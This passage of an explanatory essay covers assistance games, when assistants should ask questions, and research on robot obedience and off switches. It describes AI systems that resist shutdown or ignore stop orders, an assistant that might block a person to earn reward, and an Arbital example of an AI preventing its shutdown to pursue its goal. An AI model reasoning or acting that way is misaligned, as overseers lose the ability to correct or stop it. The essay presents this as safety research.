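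Relying on the latest evidence does not always work. The models in CUPID did best on histories in which the user had changed her mind, apparently because they gave more weight to recent conversations, which tended to be the relevant ones in those histories. The same weighting would mislead a model if the researcher had spent all of last week working with Dr. Park and then asked about Dr. Chen's paper. To use a stored preference well, a system must identify both the preference and when it applies. If neither the request nor the history makes clear whether it applies, the system can ask the user.

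### When is a question worth its cost?

Every question takes some of the user's time, so a system should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth more than the interruption. Suppose that acting correctly is worth 10 to her, acting wrongly costs her 50 and answering a question costs her 2. If the assistant's reading of her request is right with probability p, acting now is worth

10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

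If it asks and she answers clearly, it will act correctly, which is worth 10 − 2 = 8. It could also do nothing, which is worth 0.

| Probability of being right | Act now | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −20 | 8 | 0 |
| 80% | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 97% | 8.2 | 8 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 8 | 0 |

Acting becomes better than asking when 60p − 50 exceeds 8, which happens when p is above 58/60, or about 97%. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) plots the value of each option against confidence as a straight line, and the best choice at any level of confidence is the highest line. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses the related idea of expected regret to model when people ask. Here, a mistake leaves her 60 worse off than the correct action, so at 90% confidence the expected regret of acting is 0.1 × 60 = 6, which is more than she would lose by being asked.

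The threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the assistant is archiving mail and the loss from a mistake is only 5, acting is better than asking when the assistant is more than about 87% sure of its guess. If the user can also correct the mistake afterwards, so that a wrong first attempt is still worth 7 overall, acting is worth 10p + 7(1 − p), where p is the probability that the guess is right. Acting then beats asking whenever p is above one third. The assistant therefore needs to ask fewer questions when drafting a birthday message than when making a bank transfer.

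Real answers often settle only part of the matter. The general rule is to compare the best the system expects to do after hearing the answer with the best it can do now:

value of a question = expected value after the answer − value now − cost of the question

*Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an agent stop asking when no available question has a positive value by this measure. A question can't have a positive value if its answer wouldn't change what the system does, however much the answer reveals. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The food probably matters more for most pictures, but the table would matter more for a furniture catalogue.

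*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into a method called REVOIR. A language model lists several things the user might want and gives each a weight. It simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how well it could act after each answer, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

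In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, when simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked less and relied on the corrections, while the other methods asked more. However, REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one.

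All these calculations depend on the system accurately estimating how likely it is to be right. Suppose the assistant in the table estimates a 98% chance but is right only 85% of the time in such cases. It expects 8.8 from acting, so it doesn't ask. On average it gets 60 × 0.85 − 50 = 1, when a question would have given it 8.

### Do models ask at the right time?

Experiments suggest that this kind of overconfidence is common. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or made unclear three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a database task might require the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask a simulated human questions, but it answered only those that addressed one of the gaps.

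With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks at least once in three attempts. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved about 39%. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%, and its questions addressed only 14% of the gaps. On the programming tasks, the best model solved only about one in ten. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the large drops show that a model can be good at a task and still be bad at noticing what information is missing.

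Asking everything at the start would not have solved this, because many gaps became visible only once the agent had begun to work, for example when it opened the database and found no column for pit-stop speed. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions but not explore the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%.

Some gaps in a request don't keep an agent from finishing the task. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 48 tasks, each with one complete set of instructions and six versions in which something was vague or missing. They also varied the harness, the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools, which brought the total to 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When it was unclear what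 the agent was allowed to do, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that stayed within the limits fell by 73 points.

The agents were not always disobeying an instruction, since in half of the versions with unclear limits nobody had stated the relevant rule. An agent without a goal has an obvious reason to ask, but one that hasn't been told about a restriction can finish the job without noticing that anything is missing. Using results from the same systems with full instructions, Huang and colleagues estimated that answering every question the agents asked would have let them finish much of the unfinished work, but most of the violations would have remained. The owner of the inbox therefore has a reason to state prohibitions first, because the assistant is more likely to ask about anything else she leaves out.

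Thinking for longer doesn't necessarily make a model ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher levels of reasoning effort, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to whichever interpretation of the request it had chosen.

Training can help a model work out what a request leaves unsaid. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that covered the missing information. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database tasks.

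M R and colleagues trained a smaller model as an assistant that asks about pictures. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. Another language model played the user and answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant's reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description. With one question allowed per hidden detail, training raised that share from 28% to 78%. When the assistant could not ask questions, training made almost no difference, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses.

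The improvement also held with real people. In 456 sessions, 76 participants tried to recreate a picture by describing it and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions on average instead of 4.9, finished sooner and got closer to the picture, though each question was about 21 words longer. When the assistant could choose how many questions to ask simulated users, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

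The participants could look at the picture throughout, so they could find the correct answer to every question in it. But someone who asks for help designing her own kitchen may not have decided what she wants until the assistant asks.

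## What changes when the machine treats the person's goal as unknown?

The people who recreated pictures with M R and colleagues' assistant were in effect playing a cooperative game with it. Both sides did well if the new picture matched the original, but only the person could see the original. An assistance game is a mathematical model of this situation, in which a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows.

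Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the best-known version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their game, the robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what she values. They designed the game to avoid a problem with learning a person's reward function from her behaviour and giving it to a robot as its own. A robot that learned this way that someone likes coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself, not for her. Employers need incentives because employees have goals of their own, but the robot in this game has no separate goals and is limited only by not knowing everything she values.

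### The parts of the game

In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. She goes first, and the robot then works alone.

| Part of the game | In the example |
|---|---|
| World states | How many paperclips and staples she owns, and whose turn it is |
| The human's actions | Make two items: two paperclips, two staples or one of each |
| The robot's actions | Make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each |
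| Transition rule, which gives the next state | New items join her supplies |
| Reward parameters, which only she sees | θ, a number from 0 to 1 for how much she values paperclips relative to staples |
| Shared reward | θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples |
| Starting probabilities, which both know | Every θ is equally likely |

The full definition also has a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

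The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, though the rules require neither. The robot makes at least 90 items and the human makes two, so her choice matters mainly because the robot can learn from it. The robot gets the same reward as she does, so it gains from watching her closely and, if the game allows it, from asking questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built their REVOIR method on a game of this kind, in which questions, answers and corrections all count as actions.

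### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person does the task as well as she can, as if the robot weren't there. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. Working alone, she would make two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour can infer only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
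|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. She does best to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55, while an expert working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that an expert demonstration is sometimes the wrong one to give, even to a robot that assumes its demonstrator is an expert.

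They then tested the idea in a simulation. A demonstrator steered a robot around a grid in which some areas were worth more than others, and then the robot started from a random place and had to collect reward on its own. It inferred the values with the maximum entropy method that Ziebart's team had used on taxi drivers. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that area was. An "instructive" demonstrator gave up some reward to show the robot a more representative mix of places. In the researchers' illustrated example, it visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot estimated the values more accurately and lost less reward when it learned from instructive demonstrations than from expert ones.

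The robot also did best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the demonstrator's choices. It learned nothing if it assumed the choices were random. If it assumed they were perfect, many reward functions predicted the same path, and the demonstrator had no way to signal the right one. Both demonstrators were algorithms, though, so the experiment can't show whether people teach this way.

### Planning around a hidden goal

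What the person should do depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on what she would do, so the best pair of policies looks very hard to find. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the problem reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single planner works with probabilities for the hidden part of the current state.

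Planning becomes simpler if we imagine a coordinator who instructs both players before the human learns her goal, θ. The coordinator gives her a rule such as "make staples if θ is low", gives the robot an action, and then sees only what the robot sees. The hidden state combines the world state and the goal, so 100 world states and 5 possible goals make 500 hidden states. Because the goal is the only private information, the robot's current probabilities for it contain everything useful from the history. In a general cooperative game, each player may have a private history of observations, which makes planning exponentially harder.

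The result describes the best the person and the machine could do if they agreed on their policies beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that real people can't be programmed to follow their policy.

### Learning first and acting afterwards

RLHF separates learning what people want from acting on it. A reward model learns from comparisons, and training then treats its scores as correct. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that a response that fools the rater gets a high score, so training can encourage deception. The paper adds that raters usually judge one response at a time, which discourages a chatbot from asking a question now to give a better answer later. In an assistance game, fooling the person earns no reward, because the reward depends on what she actually wanted.

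In the office game, uncertainty about θ gives the robot a reason to learn more. Before the human acts, the average θ is 0.5, and the robot's best choice is to make 50 of each, worth 50. If it could learn θ before choosing, it could expect about 67.8, so the information is worth up to 17.8. A robot that was certain that θ = 0.5 would also make 50 of each, but it would place no value on learning more.

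The benefit exists only while the robot can still learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once no more evidence will arrive, the robot should maximise the average of the reward functions it considers possible. RLHF's two stages therefore lose little in a one-off task where nobody can answer questions, but much more in a long job with a person nearby. In the long job, an assistant that is unsure of the goal can start with the parts that any plausible goal would require, leave the rest until it knows more, and treat a correction as evidence about the whole task. Uncertainty can also give it a reason to let a person switch it off, a possibility studied using a related model called the off-switch game.

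### From two recipes to 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

The early games were tiny because the coordinator has to consider every way of assigning a human action to each possible goal. With 3 human actions and 6 goals, there are 3⁶ = 729 such assignments. Multiplied by 3 robot actions, that makes 2,187 options at every step.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed most of this work. Each robot plan already specifies how the robot would respond to each thing the human might do. The human knows her own goal, so the planner can calculate her best action directly and ignore all the other rules. In the example, this reduces 2,187 options to 3. The method also allows the human to be noisily rational instead of perfect.

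One test compared the older and newer methods on a cooking game in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the human wants. With three recipes, the older method took 394 seconds and the newer one took 0.11. The older method ran out of memory with four or more recipes, while the newer one solved the game with six in about 0.3 seconds.

The solutions included behaviour that nobody had programmed. In one game the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn. Waiting wastes time, but she would have prepared tomatoes if she had wanted soup, so the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich and make it. The human and robot always made the right dish when both played this way, but they failed up to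 half the time when she ignored the robot's need to learn and it interpreted her actions on that assumption.

Laidlaw and colleagues raised the number of possible goals from fewer than 20 in earlier work to over 10⁴⁰⁰. In their game, set in a version of Minecraft, a person builds a house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1, whether the person or the assistant makes it.

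Standard reinforcement learning failed because almost any block the assistant placed early in training was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best of several adjusted versions built about 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might earn more reward by keeping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

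Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It adapts AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Ordinary AlphaZero needs to know the score and the next position, and here both depend on the hidden blueprint. The new network therefore makes four predictions:

- which block belongs at each location, with probabilities
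- what the person will do next
- which assistant actions look promising
- how much reward will follow from the current position

The search uses the first two to simulate the game and the others to choose which branches to explore. The resulting assistant built about a quarter of each house and cut the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3% and saved the person about four actions.

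Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of these two assistants, and with an experienced human player. For helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant 1.7, and the human player 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed similar ones by itself.

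This is good evidence that large assistance games are solvable and that the resulting assistants can help real people. It is weaker evidence against RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant only with the imitation stage that comes before RLHF, not with RLHF itself. They explain that a rater would struggle to judge whether moving left was more helpful than moving up. Minecraft is also a favorable test for the method, since a blueprint specifies exactly which blocks are right.

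### When preferences change

In the original game, the human's preference, θ, never changes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows a different preference in every round. The human sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and then both see the reward.

An assistant's policy in this game works like a menu. Suppose the owner of an inbox can star, snooze or flag a message, and the assistant has one response to each. She picks the action whose response comes closest to what she wants that day. To help her, the assistant must learn a menu that works well across all her preferences, with responses she can predict. Each useful item adds less when the menu already has good ones, and a learning method can use this property to avoid searching the enormous number of possible menus.

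They compare the pair's total reward over T rounds with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. Their algorithms guarantee at least

(1 − 1/e) × best total − a shortfall

where 1 − 1/e is about 63%. The shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two sides agree beforehand on a code that she can use to announce a change of menu, it grows only as √T. Over 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, that is the difference between 1,000 and 100. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share than 63%, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

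The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The human must also follow an algorithm, and it must change her policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant must see the true reward after every round, which is more than most users would report. Preferences may change, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the game starts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show fundamental limits on what any assistant can guarantee if preferences react to what has happened so far. The result therefore doesn't cover someone whose tastes the assistant is shaping, though it does cover someone whose mood varies from day to day.

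### Getting the message in one move

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) look for games that are easy to solve exactly. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot each add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability that she wants the wide shape, and she puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted the wide shape would have to do this, and someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. The probability of the wide shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%. The robot still expects the tall shape and puts its block on top. If she wanted the wide shape, no move would have got it for her. The same happens whenever the starting probability is below one third, however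 rational the robot thinks she is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, meaning that she can't correct it.

Now suppose the robot expects her to think about how it will interpret her. If she wanted the tall shape, she would put her block on top, which only the tall shape allows. So if she puts it at the side, the robot can be certain after one move that she wants the wide shape. Signaling this way doesn't hinder her, because both moves were equally good for the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that whenever every goal has its own signal, and sending it doesn't make the task go any worse, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible solution to the whole game. That solution is also fast to compute.

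The proof assumes a perfectly rational human and a list of goals, with starting probabilities, that both sides know. They tested the method in simulation on the two shapes, without human participants. Milli and Dragan's earlier result, that wrongly assuming people are teaching is the worse mistake, also applies here. With the same 20% starting probability, the pair would build the wrong shape this often:

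| | She isn't teaching | She is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes she isn't | 20% | 20% |
| Robot assumes she is | 40% | 0% |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that interprets her actions as signals gives her more control, whether or not its model of her is accurate. The table partly supports them, because she can reduce the 40% to zero by learning the convention but can't reduce the 20% in the top row. Which robot is better depends on how quickly people learn how the robot interprets their actions, and only a study with people could determine that.

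### What the machine has to know already

In these games, the machine doesn't know the person's goal, but it starts with a list or range of possible goals and a probability for each. If the real goal has a probability of zero, Bayes' rule can never raise it, and more evidence only makes the machine more confident in a wrong goal. Listing the possible goals is easy when they are blueprints for houses, but nobody has a list of everything people might want from an assistant. REVOIR gets its list from a language model instead, so the list is only as good as the model's guesses.

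*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that doesn't try to infer the programmer's goal. It learns to write the predictable parts of a program and to stop where the next step becomes hard to predict, leaving the real decisions to the programmer. This avoids wrong guesses about the programmer's goal, but the assistant can't help much with those decisions.

The machine also needs a model of how people behave, and the usual one, noisily rational choice, can be badly wrong. Of the eight models Laidlaw and colleagues tried, one close to noisily rational choice finished 96% of a house in five minutes, when real people had finished 42%. The models that planned purely for reward, including this one, also produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of real players, which required recordings of people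 doing the task. In Malik and colleagues' cooking game, success fell from over 90% to about 70% when the human was rational but didn't teach, and to about 40% when her choices were also noisy. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) reports that a person who is still learning what she likes can end up worse off with an assistant that ignores this than with no assistant.

An assistance game in its standard form assumes that the human knows her reward function. The woman designing her own kitchen doesn't yet know hers, and the game doesn't model preferences that she works out along the way.

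No company is publicly known to train a leading chatbot by solving an assistance game, though one might be doing so, since developers don't publish their full methods. But as recently as September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues wrote that existing solvers can't handle conversations and goals in ordinary language.

Researchers have come closer with smaller models. Laidlaw and colleagues sketched a possible setup in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task, the assistant tries to help, and another model that can see the task judges the result. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes almost exactly this kind of training, with simulated users based on real chatbot conversations. M R and colleagues trained their picture assistant in a similar way.

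These systems keep the incentive to ask, but they bring back an older problem, because the reward used in training can omit things the person wants. The theory defines the reward as whatever the person really wants, while training uses a judge's score against a written description of the task. An assistant trained this way is uncertain about which task it has, but not about whether the description is complete.

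## When should a machine disobey an order to serve the person who gave it?

In an assistance game, the machine tries to maximize the person's reward and treats her orders only as evidence of that reward. People sometimes give orders that go against their own wishes. The owner of the inbox might tap "delete" on a receipt she meant to keep, and an assistant that had a good estimate of her preferences could serve her better by keeping it. But if the assistant is allowed to overrule her, it may also do so when she is right.

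*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this trade-off mathematically. In each round, a person orders an action, and the robot then chooses whether to take that action or a different one. An action's reward is the sum of its features multiplied by weights that only she knows. She is noisily rational, and the robot learns about the weights from her orders. Its actions in one round don't affect the options in the next.

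They define two quantities:

- Obedience is the probability that the robot does what she ordered.
- Autonomy advantage is the average extra reward from the robot's action, compared with the action she ordered.

A robot that always obeys a person has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0. To get her a better result than her orders would, it has to disobey some of them.

### An order as one piece of evidence

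Suppose keeping receipts is worth either 2 more or 2 less to the owner than deleting them, and the assistant initially considers both equally likely. With β = 2, the owner gives the order that suits her σ(1) = 73% of the time. Each order to keep a receipt therefore multiplies the odds that she wants receipts kept by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each order to delete one divides the odds by the same amount.

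She orders the assistant to keep eight of the first nine receipts and delete the other. She then orders it to delete the tenth. From these eight orders to keep and two to delete, the assistant calculates odds of about 400 to 1, or a 99.8% probability, that she would be better off if it kept the tenth receipt.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that reasons this way never does worse, on average, than a blindly obedient one. The robot averages the possible weights, given everything she has ordered, and takes the best action for that average. Because rewards are weighted sums of features, this action also has the highest average reward. The ordered action is always one of the options, so the robot disobeys only when another action has a higher expected reward. The proof assumes that the robot has the right starting probabilities and model of her mistakes.

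They also prove that the best robot is blindly obedient only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never makes mistakes, each order rules out every set of weights under which another action would have been better. Her latest order is then the best action under all the weights that remain, so the robot has no reason to do anything else. If she does make mistakes, the robot will eventually know her weights well enough to recognise some of her mistaken orders.

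A third theorem shows that any method whose estimate settles on her true weights eventually gains the largest possible advantage, which is the gap in value between the best orders she could give and the ones she does give. By then, the robot obeys her only as often as her orders are the best available.

The team simulated a robot that chose from 10 actions in each round, with 10 features, β = 2, and randomly drawn weights and features. The robot earned more than a blindly obedient one, and its advantage approached the maximum. Its obedience fell as the theorem predicts. When the simulated person was less rational, the robot's advantage grew more slowly because her orders were weaker evidence, but it ended up higher.

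### The first order

How soon a robot starts to disobey depends on how it estimates its owner's preference weights. Suppose the assistant starts out 90% sure that its owner wants receipts kept, because most people do, and her first order is to delete one. The order lowers the odds that she wants receipts kept from 9:1 to about 3.3:1, or 77%, so the assistant would disobey it.

A maximum-likelihood learner would obey, because it ignores the starting probabilities and chooses the weights that make her orders most probable. After a single order, those are weights under which the order was right. Milli and colleagues prove that this learner follows a first order whenever any other robot that acts on an estimate of her weights would. (They limit the size of the weights, because otherwise larger weights would always make the order slightly more probable.) The learner disobeys a first order only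 if no weights could make that order the best choice. For example, if one action lowers every feature by 1, another changes nothing and a third raises every feature by 1, no weights make changing nothing the single best choice.

Maximum likelihood also makes the robot less sensitive to errors about how noisy she is. If a maximum likelihood learner has the wrong β, its estimated weights are all too large or too small by the same factor, so it still picks the same actions. A learner that uses starting probabilities doesn't have this protection. If the assistant had assumed β = 0.5 instead of 2, it would have cut the 90% to 14% after her first order and obeyed. But the protection covers only the amount of noise, and the theorem no longer applies if her mistakes follow a different pattern from noisily rational choice.

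### Missing features

Now suppose that both receipts she ordered deleted were duplicates, but the assistant's model doesn't include whether a message is a duplicate. Its calculation doesn't change, so it is still 99.8% sure that her last order was a mistake, even though both orders were right. As long as most of her receipts were originals, it would keep the duplicates no matter how often she told it to delete them.

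Milli and colleagues found the same problem in their simulations. Robots that lacked some of the relevant features were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with the right model, but still eventually reached the maximum advantage. An extra feature gives the robot another way to make sense of an order that would otherwise look like a mistake, so designers are safer including too many features than too few.

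The team also proposed a way for a robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, whatever they are. For each one, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had received. A maximum-likelihood learner with the right features should nearly always pass this check. A robot that often fails probably has the wrong features, so it obeys every order from then on. In the simulations, the check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

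The paper concludes that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. The case of the duplicate receipts supports this advice, because the assistant could not have detected the problem from its level of confidence.

### The off switch

An order to stop differs from other orders because people often give it when they no longer trust the machine's judgement. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist such an order, since a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether uncertainty about the goal could remove that reason.

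In their game, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to her, and only she knows which.

| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 |
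| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |

A perfect judge allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the robot gains by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, deferring is never worse than the other choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Its lead over the next best choice is

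min(P(good) × average gain, P(bad) × average loss)

which here is min(5, 4) = 4.

If she instead makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

5(1 − e) − 4e = 5 − 9e

Deferring to her beats acting only while e is below 4/9. At e = 1/2, her decision is a coin toss, so the robot would learn nothing about the action from being switched off. Deferring is then worth 0.5, halfway between acting and switching off.

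A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Deferring is best if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% of the time |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8 | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

A robot that is certain about a person's preferences defers to her only if she is perfectly rational, since any chance that she will make a mistake makes it better for the robot to act on its own. People would sometimes want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

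The calculation above assumes that she errs equally often whether the stakes are high or low. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly modelled an irrational human as someone who picks the worse option. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, call that model unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume noisily rational choice, so she errs less often when more is at stake. Under that assumption, deferring in the 50% case remains the better choice until β reaches about 41, when she allows a good action 56% of the time and a bad one 45%.

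For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution, they derive a general formula:

incentive to defer = variance × responsiveness − |average value| × P(she overrules it)

Responsiveness is the average rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value. The term after the minus sign is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The term before it is the benefit that comes from her decisions depending on the action's true value.

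Designers could strengthen the incentive to defer by making the robot less sure than the evidence justifies, but this would also make it worse at choosing which action to propose. In the researchers' simulations, extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive but eventually made the robot less useful, and the loss in usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### When a "no" might not mean no

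*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even slight doubt about the human's answers can stop a confident machine from deferring. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, all equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If it asks and she answers accurately, it books only when she would like the hotel. The booking is worth 45 on average in those cases, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only 0.5 more than booking without asking.

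Now suppose her answer has a small probability, ε, of not matching her preference, perhaps because the assistant misheard her or she is deceiving herself. Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 when ε is above about 1.2%.

At 2%, for example, a "no" from Alice leaves a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. She would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose only 5 if she didn't, so booking it anyway still gains her about 2.8 on average. Hearing her answer does no harm, but the assistant expects a worse result if it has to follow it. A machine can therefore benefit from information about people's preferences and still not defer to them.

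Neth adds that some machines might not value the information either. Designers may want a machine to give extra weight to the worst case, and under some decision rules that do this, the machine avoids free information because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, and a machine that allows for errors in its own updating can have a reason to refuse evidence.

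Benavoli and colleagues reply that approximate updating is still much better than ignoring uncertainty. In 1,000 simulated cases, robots learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Three others tracked their uncertainty with approximations of varying quality, and made broadly similar decisions to one another. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that if asking carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfect judge. Their results support building machines that track uncertainty, but a machine can do this correctly and still be confident enough to overrule Alice, so Neth's problem remains.

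### Errors that the machine can't see

The theorems in favour of deferring assume that the machine's uncertainty covers the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers what happens when a programmer has made a mistake that the machine doesn't know about. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original assistance game.)

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which. In one robot out of ten, a sign error in the code turns the −50 into +54, so the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders. Even complete uncertainty about which value is right gives it no reason to obey, because it would make the same choice either way.

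A faulty robot and a truly harmful action coincide 5% of the time, and she loses 50 when they do, or 2.5 on average. She can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so no way of giving orders makes the robot worth using. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, since a faulty robot ignores that order for the same reason.

If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the button, she can order the safe action and press the button when the robot does something else. Working robots then earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But this fails if the robot can take a route on which nobody can press the button. Carey considers two ways to remove the incentive to do that:

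- A large reward for shutting down makes faulty robots shut down, but working ones shut down too, and nobody gets any use from them.
- A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the button costs it something. It fails if avoiding the button brings even a tiny benefit, such as parts that the robot can reuse.

The check that Milli and colleagues proposed can also miss such errors. Suppose a robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot predicts the person's orders perfectly during the trial period, so it passes, but then it performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would never obey her orders to shut down after the trial.

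Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module whose code engineers can verify, and which works even if the rest of the system has serious mistakes. The example shows that an off switch that works only when the machine's reward function is right gives no protection when that function is wrong, which is when people would most need it. The example can't show how often such failures would happen, because its one-in-ten error rate is invented.

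### Fully updated deference

Even without a coding error, a machine could stop deferring once it had learned enough. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that covered AI alignment, describes an AI that considers three utility functions possible. When it starts to act on one of them and sees its programmers walking towards the off switch, it concludes that this function was wrong and that the other two are equally likely.

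Suppose a compromise between the two remaining functions would score 40 under either. People working without the AI would score 60, because they know which function is right. Shutting down is then better than compromising. But the AI could also prevent the shutdown, watch people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one, for a score of perhaps 95.

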